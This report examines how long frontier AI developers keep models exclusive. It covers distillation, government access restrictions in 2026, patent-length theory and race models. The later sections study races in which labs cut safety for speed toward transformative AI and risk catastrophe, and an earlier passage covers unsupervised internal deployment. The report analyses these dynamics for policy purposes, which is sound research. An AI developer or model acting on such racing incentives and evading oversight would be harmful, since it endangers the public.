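# How long developers keep frontier AI models to themselves, and what that does to safety and diffusion

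## What exclusive access is and how its length is counted

Exclusive access is the period in which only a frontier model's developer, or the developer and partners it chooses, can use the model. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep a new model for their own staff or share it with partners, and may open it to the public months later or never.

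Staged access, as the term is now used, means opening a model to successive groups of users in a planned order. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps, to give people time to study each version before the next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this as the precedent for later phased releases. Staged access became a major policy issue in 2026, after Anthropic limited a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws to a small group of firms (Project Glasswing) and the US government began to intervene in who could use the strongest models. Much of the argument is about whether a developer that has a model to itself for longer spends more on making it safe, and what others lose while they wait.

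### Counting the months

A developer's "head start" can mean any of several periods, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A developer finishes a model on 1 January. Only its own staff use it until 1 March, when chosen partners get access. On 1 June it goes on sale to everyone. On 1 August a rival finishes an equally capable model and sells it the same day. On 1 October somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it.

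| Period | Begins | Ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only use | January, model finished | March, partners get access | 2 |
| Access window for partners | March, partners get access | June, public sale | 3 |
| Exclusive access in total | January, model finished | June, public sale | 5 |
| Lead over the nearest rival | January, model finished | August, rival finishes its model | 7 |
| Lag of open-weight models | January, model finished | October, weights published | 9 |

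Exclusive access ends in June, but the lead lasts two more months, during which anyone can buy the capability and only one company sells it. The lead can also end before exclusive access does. If the rival had finished in April, the lead would have lasted three months, but the developer could still have kept its own model from the public until June.

Outsiders rarely know when a model was finished. If they count from one public release to the next, the lead in the example shrinks from seven months to two and the open-weight lag from nine to four. A rival's delay before release also distorts the figure. If the rival finished its model in May but waited until August to release it, the true lead would be four months, but the release dates would be the same. The start of an access window can be hard to determine too. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, but *Does Frontier AI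 Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that its launch partners were already using the model in March.

The open-weight lag depends on whether developers choose to publish their weights as well as on what they can build. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported in December that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open weights, has set conditions under which it would restrict them. If others do the same, the lag could lengthen without any change in what each developer can build.

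*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, the rival's model and the open-weight one would both count as frontier models on the day they appeared, even if the first developer had a better model by then. A one-year margin suits an auditor deciding whom to inspect, but it is too coarse for measuring leads of a few months.

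### What exclusivity rests on

A developer's exclusive access comes from several sources of uneven strength, mainly secrecy, and has no fixed legal term like a patent's. While the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers only send requests and receive answers, nobody else can run the model. Trade secret law adds legal protection. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that this protection could be particularly effective where outsiders see only a system's output.

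The protection works only against a competitor who gets the secret by "improper means", which Nolan and Fitzgerald's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* lists as theft, bribery, espionage and the like. A rival that reaches the same capability through its own research owes the first developer nothing. Secrecy can therefore prolong exclusive access to a particular model indefinitely, but it cannot stop rivals from catching up.

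Contracts restrict what people with access may do with a model. Partners accept conditions on its use, and ordinary customers accept terms that commonly forbid them to train a competing model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that a court would enforce the ban. Copyright probably does not cover the model's weights or outputs, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer posts a model's outputs online, a third party who never accepted the terms can train on them. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and the only sanction in use was suspending accounts.

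A developer keeps its lead mostly because rivals need computing power, data and skilled people to catch up. Distillation reduces how much of these they need. Leicht's *Cut Off* puts the "fast followers" six to nine months behind the frontier and attributes part of their success to distillation. Events in late 2026 suggest that rivals slow down when distillation becomes harder. Citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, and had slowed its competitor Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. It also expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more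 if it lost all access to computing power abroad, which a US rule in force since 19 November restricts.

Blocking distillation and limiting computing power affect different stages of model development. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and uses enormous computing power, while post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly hampers post-training, and so the updates between flagships, whereas limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships themselves. According to The Business Times, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta as answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to collect. A leading developer's safeguards therefore do less to protect its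 lead when a near-equal competitor's model is easier to copy.

Governments can also create exclusivity. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government early access to their most capable models. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, according to RUSI, the Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer. Two weeks after the directive, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the government had let Mythos 5 return to a small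 group of defenders. It also reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases. Whatever the formal position, developers no longer decide alone how long exclusivity lasts. The order also adds a period of government access to the count. O'Brien describes government vetting of up to 30 days before public release, and RUSI interprets the order as giving the government a preview before any other trusted partner. In the invented case, that period would fill February, or delay the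 partners' access until April if the developer needed both of its first two months.

Patents and copyright play a small part in keeping models exclusive. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, finds that no single right covers an AI system. Copyright may protect the code, a patent may protect an eligible method, and the weights are protected as trade secrets. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) reaches a similar view from France. Developers also have practical reasons to prefer secrecy. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) points out that a patent application can disclose the invention to competitors after as little as 18 months, and that the patent's owner would struggle to detect infringement inside somebody else's model. Eighteen months is also twice as long as it took for an open-weight model to match the invented model.

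### The trade-off

A developer can use a period of exclusive access for safety investment, meaning money, computing power, staff and time spent on testing a model and reducing the harm it may do, but it may also use the period for other things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two. According to the paper, when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research allows more time for that progress, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little.

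Other people can use the time too. If a new model is good at breaking into software, firms can use it to search the software they maintain for flaws before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI gives this reason for limiting GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to vetted security customers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Another argument for exclusive access is commercial. Leicht doubts that developers can keep recovering their research costs if each model earns well for only six months before somebody distils it. He gives no figures, and whether developers can recover their costs would depend heavily on how much they can sell in that time.

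But exclusivity also holds back diffusion, the spread of a capability to people and organisations beyond its first holders, so those who are waiting lose whatever they could have done with the model in the meantime. Leicht accepts the security case for some restriction but still thinks the economic cost is real, because people discover what a model is good for by trying it at scale. Early access also gives its holders an advantage over competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a formal model of AI markets in which a supplier that reserves its best class of model for itself and its partners earns profits that ordinary competition among lesser models does not erode. RUSI similarly suggests that being named a trusted partner in the government's circle may be a commercial advantage.

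A long wait before release does not guarantee caution, because the developer may be relying on the model throughout, which carries its own risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that there appear to be no rules for this "internal deployment". Public releases attract criticism, and companies often respond to it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use produces no such feedback, and governments generally cannot see it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover internal use as well as public releases.

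The length of exclusive access also affects developers still competing to finish first. If the winner can expect a year of exclusivity instead of two months, developers have more reason to skip a test that might lose them first place. Longer exclusivity can therefore make contenders hurry, even though it lets the winner slow down. Which effect is larger depends on how close the contenders are and on what they expect to happen if they lose.

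### Why ample time may not be enough

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $40 million in wages, computing power and lost sales, and would prevent an expected $200 million in harm. Most of that harm would fall on outsiders, such as hospitals whose systems criminals break into. The developer would bear only $10 million of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considers only its own finances would skip the month, even though the extra testing would make the world $160 million better off, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting.

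If the same developer has a long lead, a month's delay loses fewer sales, and the cost of testing falls to $15 million. That is still more than the developer's $10 million share of the harm, so it skips the test. The lead makes testing cheaper but doesn't make the developer bear more of the harm. The developer would run the test if the cost fell below $10 million, if its share of the harm rose enough (through liability, for instance), or if a regulator required it. Not all companies consider only their own losses, and staff who care about harm to others will influence the decision, but a rule that only lengthened exclusivity would depend on such companies and staff.

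*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. The obvious example is a fault that customers notice and can respond to by changing supplier. The paper also argues that competition can produce too much safety research or too little, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. It finds that forward-looking research into rare catastrophes is neglected. A developer's own losses are a poor guide to the harm from such catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

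### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models calculate what developers would do if they weighed costs and benefits in a stated way. They can show when a longer lead should raise or lower safety spending, but the number of months they produce depends on the input values. Besanson acknowledges this and presents his firm-level results as comparisons of risk under stated assumptions, not as measurements.

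Mosk treats Project Glasswing as a natural experiment, which is an event that gives some people access to something and leaves others without it, so that a researcher who did not arrange it can compare the two groups. His data can show what changed at firms that had the model, relative to firms that did not. However, Anthropic chose the firms that got access, and his main comparison group consists of Chinese companies that work under different disclosure rules. The data cover the flaws that firms disclosed, but not the flaws that remain or whether users installed the fixes. Mosk also studies only one access window, so he cannot tell whether a window twice as long would have done better.

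Records of leads and testing times show what developers have done, with the gaps in dating already described, but it is seldom clear from them why a developer waited. Estimates of what is lost by waiting depend on assumptions about how useful the model would have been and how quickly people would have adopted it. Medicines, software flaws and banking have much longer histories, including some cases in which the length of a protected period varied and researchers could follow the results. The analogy with AI models is weak, however, because a drug's exclusivity rests on patents and regulators and lasts for years, and a copy of a drug does not help anyone design the next one.

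## Economic theory: how the length of exclusivity affects safety spending

Economists have studied the length of exclusivity mainly through patents. An invention can cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a firm that expects instant copies may never start. A patent lets the inventor be the only seller for a fixed time and charge more than competition would allow, and the expected profit justifies the spending on research. In 1969 the economist William Nordhaus set out a theory of how long patents should last. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain in *Intellectual Property* that patent length has to balance encouraging invention, which on its own would favour patents that never expire, against cheap access, which on its own would favour having no patents.

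Nordhaus compared what society gains and loses when the patent term gets slightly longer. *Patents and Research Investments* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016) gives a modern version, in which a firm pursues an invention if the chance of success, times the length of the monopoly, times the profit per year, at least covers the cost. A hypothetical project that costs $10 million, has an even chance of success and would earn $1 million a month if it succeeded needs 20 months of monopoly. Extending patents from 19 to 20 months would therefore secure this invention, but it would also keep prices high for another month on inventions that firms would have made anyway. Some people who would have bought at the competitive price would go without, a loss that economists call deadweight loss. At the best term, one more month would bring in new inventions worth exactly as much as the extra deadweight loss.

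Using the formula requires knowing how much a longer term of exclusivity affects research, and Budish and colleagues find "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on that. Two studies they review, one of Japan's 1988 patent reforms and one of policy shifts in 60 countries over 150 years, did not find that stronger patents led domestic firms to do more research. However, a reform in one country may change worldwide profits too little to have a detectable effect. A third study linked 114 extra days of protection to 21 per cent more patent filings, but acknowledged that applicants might only have changed their filing dates.

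Many firms invest without needing a patent because being first is itself profitable. Scherer (2015) cites a survey by Edwin Mansfield in which companies said that only about 14 per cent of the inventions they introduced had depended on patent protection. For the other inventions, an extra month of protection is pure loss in Nordhaus's terms. Frontier developers already spend heavily with little help from patents, so the case for giving them longer exclusivity must rest largely on safety.

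### Replacing inventions with avoided harm

Nordhaus's method can be used to estimate how long developers should wait, for safety's sake, before sharing a model, if avoided harm takes the place of extra inventions. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window" in which large organisations have much better models than everyone else and can design safety procedures before such models become ubiquitous.

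Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model immediately would cause an expected harm of 100. Releasing it after T months of exclusive access reduces the expected harm to 100·exp(-T/6), so the harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Each month without public access causes a loss of 5.

| Months of exclusive access | Remaining harm | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
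| 3 | 61 | 15 | 76 |
| 7.2 | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| 12 | 14 | 60 | 74 |
| 18 | 5 | 90 | 95 |

After T months of waiting, harm is falling at a rate of (100/6)·exp(-T/6) a month. This rate starts at about 16.7 and drops to 5, the loss from a month of restricted use, after about 7.2 months, so that is the best T. If the monthly loss is 10 instead of 5, the best T falls to about 3.1 months. If the monthly loss is above about 16.7, the best T is zero, because even the first day of waiting does more harm than it prevents.

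Doubling the initial harm or halving the monthly cost adds about 4.2 months to the best T. Halving or doubling the pace of safety work shortens it. At half the pace, harm falls as 100·exp(-T/12) and the best T drops from 7.2 months to about 6.1, because each month of waiting achieves less. At twice the pace, the best T is about 5.7 months, because the developer finishes most of the work early. With these costs, no pace of work justifies waiting more than about 7.4 months, so the slowness of safety research is a weaker argument for a long wait than it seems.

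A patented product is usually on sale from the start, so only people who can't afford the monopoly price go without it. When a developer withholds a model, nobody outside the chosen group can use it, however much they would pay. A month of exclusive access can therefore do far more harm than a month of patent protection.

The curve also assumes that the developer works on safety throughout the T months. If the developer spends that time training its next model instead, the harm stays near 100 and the best T is zero. A planner setting T therefore needs to know how the developer will use the time, which Nordhaus's method takes as given.

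### Length against breadth

A patent also has breadth, which is how much it stops other people from doing. In *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, Gilbert and Shapiro (1990) asked which combination of length and breadth gives an inventor a required reward with the least harm to everyone else. They treated breadth as the inventor's power to raise the price and identified conditions under which the best patent is narrow but lasts forever.

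In an invented example, a product has 100 possible buyers, and the value they place on a month's use is spread evenly from $0 to $100 above the cost of providing it. At a mark-up of $50, half of them buy. The seller earns $2,500 a month, and the buyers who drop out lose $1,250 of value. At a mark-up of $10, 90 buy, the seller earns $900 a month, and the buyers who drop out lose $50. The seller needs about 2.8 months to earn $2,500 at this lower mark-up, and the total loss over that time is about $140. Leaving interest aside, the longer monopoly with the lower mark-up gives the seller the same reward for about a ninth of the loss.

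If the purpose of exclusivity is to reward the developer, Gilbert and Shapiro's result implies that a long period as the only seller, at a modest margin, is better than a short period of withholding the model. Withholding is the opposite extreme from a modest margin, because people outside the chosen group cannot buy access at any price. The result has no bearing on how much time a developer needs for testing, which is a separate purpose.

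Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best patents are broad enough to prevent imitation and last only long enough to give the inventor the necessary reward. In Gallini's model, rivals can "invent around" a patent by designing a legal substitute. Suppose that a substitute costs $30 million to design and would earn a rival $2 million a month until the patent expires. A 12-month patent attracts no imitators, since a rival would earn at most $24 million. A 24-month patent does attract them, and the inventor then shares the market for much of the extra year. A longer term may therefore add little to the inventor's reward, while rivals waste money duplicating what already exists.

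Evidence from American drug patents gives some support to this mechanism. In *Evaluating the US Pharmaceutical Patent Policy*, Izhak, Saxell and Takalo (2021) estimate that one more year of effective protection raises the rate of generic entry before expiry by about five percentage points.

The choice between long and short patents also depends on licensing and on buyers' alternatives. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that an inventor can license rivals before they spend money on imitation, which can make long, narrow patents the better choice again. Klemperer (1990), in *How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?*, points out that a broad patent keeps buyers from settling for an inferior unpatented version, but also allows higher prices, which drive some of them out of the market. Meller (2022), in *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments*, reviewed a decade of models and found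 that the best length is finite in some and infinite in others. Citing patent theory for a particular number of months of exclusive access therefore means choosing one model among many.

### When the model is outdated within months

The legal term may matter little in practice. In the calculation by Budish and colleagues, effective exclusivity lasts for the shorter of the patent term and the product's useful life. If a better AI model makes the present one obsolete after eight months, a 20-year right is worth no more to the developer than a 12-month right, and it causes users no extra loss.

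*Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress* (O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse, 1998) defines effective patent life as the time until a patent expires or a better product displaces it. The paper distinguishes protection against imitations from protection against improved products. Secrecy and contracts give a frontier developer some protection against imitations but almost none against improved products, so its effective exclusivity depends mostly on how fast its rivals build better models. To lengthen that exclusivity substantially, a government would have to hold back the better models as well as the cheap copies, and the public would lose the benefit of both.

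Holding back improvements could also hurt the developers it was meant to help. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, study industries in which each invention builds on earlier ones and different firms pursue different lines of research. In their model, imitation can raise an inventor's expected profit, because rivals use what they learn from copying to make advances that the inventor can then build on. AI research appears to resemble these industries fairly well, though it is hard to say how well the description fits any one company.

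Distillation makes imitation cheap. In Gallini's terms, if copying costs $4 million instead of $30 million and still earns $2 million a month, any protected period longer than two months attracts a copier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also argues that copying works badly for long tasks, because the copy learns the stronger model's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes. A developer may therefore keep its advantage in long autonomous work after losing it in short answers.

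*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models an established developer whose competitor buys its outputs, trains a cheaper and somewhat worse model on them, and sells that model. The developer can earn much less profit than it would against a competitor that got its training data elsewhere, though it recovers a little by selling the outputs. Users can gain because they have a better second choice. The paper then adds a regulator that fines copiers and forces them out of the market. If the regulator can detect copying reliably enough, a large enough fine stops distillation completely, but the developer can then charge a monopoly price.

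The developer can also defend itself without a regulator by training a small, cheap model from its own data and undercutting the copier. Sen and colleagues call this self-distillation. It can always drive the copier out, but it is not always profitable. In effect, the developer accepts a lower price to discourage entry, much as a patent holder does by licensing. The paper does not model time, so it does not estimate how many months of exclusivity a fine or a cheap model would preserve.

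Outsiders can copy a model through distillation only once they have access to its outputs. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself avoids this risk but earns nothing from sales. Opening access brings in revenue but also exposes the model to copying.

### More to lose and a larger prize

A longer period of profit makes winning worth more, which gives competitors a reason to hurry at the expense of safety. But it also gives the winner a reason to be more careful, because it would lose more from an accident that ended its sales.

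The following model is only an illustration. A developer chooses a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (the most possible). It finishes ahead of its rival with probability p(s), which falls as s rises, because testing takes time. If it wins, an accident happens with probability h(1-s), where h is the risk with no safety work at all. Without an accident the developer earns π a month for T months. After an accident it earns nothing and bears d, its own part of the damage. The safety work costs c(s) in any case. The developer picks the s that gives the largest value of

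p(s)·[(1 - h(1-s))·πT - h(1-s)·d] - c(s).

T appears only alongside p(s)·(1 - h(1-s)), which is the chance of both winning and avoiding an accident, and so of collecting the profit. The longer T is, the more that chance matters to the developer. With the rival's choice fixed, a longer T therefore raises safety only if a little more safety makes the developer likelier to collect, which requires

p·h > |p′|·(1 - h(1-s)),

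where |p′| is the chance of winning lost per unit of safety. The left side is the benefit of fewer accidents, and the right side is the cost of falling behind.

With h = 0.2, p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the two sides are equal when |p′| is about 0.11. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the accident risk from 10 to 8 per cent. A longer T encourages this extra safety if it reduces the developer's 50 per cent chance of winning by less than about 1.1 percentage points, but discourages it if the reduction is three points.

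To see how large the effect can be, suppose the developer earns 10 a month, loses 60 after an accident and pays 10s² for a safety level of s. Going from no safety to full safety lowers its chance of winning by 5 percentage points in a loose race and by 30 in a tight one. In both races, its chance of winning is 50 per cent at s = 0.5.

| Race | Months of profit | Safety chosen | Risk of an accident after winning |
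|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6 | 0.48 | 10% |
| Loose | 12 | 0.62 | 8% |
| Tight | 6 | 0.14 | 17% |
| Tight | 12 | 0 | 20% |

Doubling the months of profit makes the developer in the loose race noticeably safer, but the developer in the tight race then chooses no safety at all. Making the developer bear more of the damage increases safety in both races. If d rises from 60 to 120 in the tight race with six months of profit, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.39 instead of 0.14, and the accident risk falls to about 12 per cent. Bearing more of the damage makes an accident worse for the developer and winning less attractive, and here both effects increase safety.

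In this model, a longer T can raise safety only when the expense c(s) is what limits it, not when the developer is short of time. If safety only slowed development, a developer that bears some of the damage would choose more safety than the level that gives it the best chance of collecting the profit, because the extra safety also reduces the damage it bears. A longer T would put more profit at stake, which would move the developer back towards speed.

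Economists who study patent races have long worried about the effects of a larger prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work and credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives among AI developers. This effect applies only while the race is undecided. If a government unexpectedly lengthens the exclusivity of a developer that has already won, p no longer depends on s and only the fear of losing profit remains, so safety rises. But this works only once, because other developers will then expect similar treatment for the next model and race harder for it.

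A longer period of exclusive access does not necessarily mean more months of profit. The invented developer at the start of this report kept its model from the public for five months, then had two months of sales before an equal rival appeared. If a rule made it wait a sixth month but did not delay its rival, it would have only one month of sales. It might earn something from partners during the extra month, but otherwise the rule would reduce both what it had to lose and what it could win. In the economic model, T would be smaller even though the period of exclusive access was longer. A rule that delayed both companies equally would preserve the two months of sales.

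### Does the profit go to safety, and does an accident end it?

Economic theory gives little reason to expect a developer to spend more on safety just because it earns more. People sometimes defend long exclusivity on the simpler grounds that it would, but the model does not rely on this. A company that maximises profit spends on safety until another dollar spent would bring back less than a dollar, and extra revenue does not change that calculation. The company may put the money into computing power for its next AI model or return it to investors. The argument is stronger for a developer that is short of cash and cannot borrow, or one whose managers care about safety for its own sake but have lacked the funds to spend more on it.

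*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when investing in safety is profitable. It models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, so a safer model is worth more to them and the developer can charge more for it. But the developer negotiates the fee separately with each firm and captures only part of the value its safety work creates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

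In Tsoy's model, the developer tends to invest more when it has more bargaining power. A longer lead might therefore increase safety spending if it left customers with fewer alternatives, although Tsoy does not model the length of a lead. He also considers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, whose victims may not be customers and so have no fee to negotiate. Like Sen and colleagues, he does not test his theoretical results against what developers spend.

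Exclusivity is also an indirect way to pay for safety. Gallini and Scotchmer argue that when a public sponsor can observe an invention's costs and value, it does better to pay for the invention on delivery out of general revenue, which avoids monopoly prices. By the same reasoning, a government that could verify safety work could buy it directly, whereas exclusivity rewards the winner whether or not it did any. But a government that cannot tell good safety work from bad may pay for something worthless. Tsoy finds that subsidies can increase safety investment without reducing companies' profits, but subsidies need public money.

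The assumption that an accident ends the developer's profit is easier to doubt. Suppose the developer keeps half its profit stream after an accident, because customers stay or a suspension is short. In the example, the threshold for |p′| then falls from about 0.11 to 0.05. If it keeps nine-tenths, the threshold is about 0.01, and if it keeps everything, a longer T reduces safety whenever safety reduces speed at all. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that sales of a frontier model can stop overnight, but some users had Mythos 5 back within about two weeks. The fear of losing profit would be strong only if an accident did more lasting commercial damage than that.

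That fear is also weaker when accidents are rare. With h at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the threshold for |p′| again falls to about 0.01, so raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 has no net benefit if it lowers the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. A longer T is therefore more likely to encourage work on frequent faults than on unlikely catastrophes.

The model also treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a rival that expects the same T has the same incentive to cut testing. If it does, the first developer may lose more ground for each week it spends on safety.

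## Models of AI races: when a lead helps safety and when it harms it

The calculation at the end of the last section held the rival's behaviour fixed. In a race model, every developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that the others face the same decision. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. The models differ on how a lead affects safety. In some, developers cut safety because they hope to get ahead, while in others only a developer that is well ahead can be careful without being overtaken.

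### Teams that choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model that several later papers cite or extend. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1-s.

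In this model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1-e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, suggests that e may be low for commercial reasons, either because being first may bring little advantage or because a disaster may threaten an economy that the losers depend on.

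Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But its AI would also be riskier if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(e·n), so the teams choose that level, or complete safety if it is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A smaller μ does too, because the teams then differ less in capability and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

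Knowledge of capabilities changes the risk as well. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to plan for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, it also learns that it is unlikely to win without skimping on safety, while a narrow leader knows that a rival is close behind. But the risk is not always higher when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. With μ = 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public.

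When everything is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. Let Δ be the capability gap between the top two teams, s the leader's safety level, and e the enmity between teams. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning would be worth at most s-Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1-e). These are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

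Longer exclusivity could raise both parts of that fraction. A longer lead raises Δ and makes the leader safer. But a rule that promised the winner more months as the only seller would leave less for the losers, which raises enmity, e, and makes the leader less safe. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.6.

The model cannot be used to estimate what a team would gain from a six-month lead, because it does not represent time. Teams choose once and learn nothing about safety during the race.

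### Three labs competing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models a race that takes place over months. The race spans a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

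A lab's computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the computing power it uses for capability research only doubles the pace of that research. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast by the end. A lab going at full speed therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and about three more to finish.

Safety knowledge accumulates over the same months. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Having a capable model in use adds risk every month, and each step up to a stronger model adds further risk. Slowing down therefore lets a lab reach each level knowing more about safety, but keeps it at that level longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and in Gan's calculations neither racing labs nor an industry acting together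 would slow down.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

Gan then calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. An industry acting as one loses only 0.25 per cent of its value by waiting a month, since one of its labs will get the prize anyway. It therefore accepts any month's delay that removes at least that much hazard.

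A lab that slows alone loses the same 0.25 per cent, plus about 2.5 per cent because its rivals become likelier to take the prize. Its delay also removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. It therefore accepts the month only if the same delay by all three labs would remove at least 8.3 per cent, 33 times the industry's figure. In general, N racing labs stop slowing down when the hazard removed by one more month equals

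N·r + κ(N-1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, the stopping point is simply r.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
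| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the danger from its own research while still competing, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap when done first,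 20 per cent when done second and 44 per cent on average, so the uncounted danger then matters more on average than the contest.

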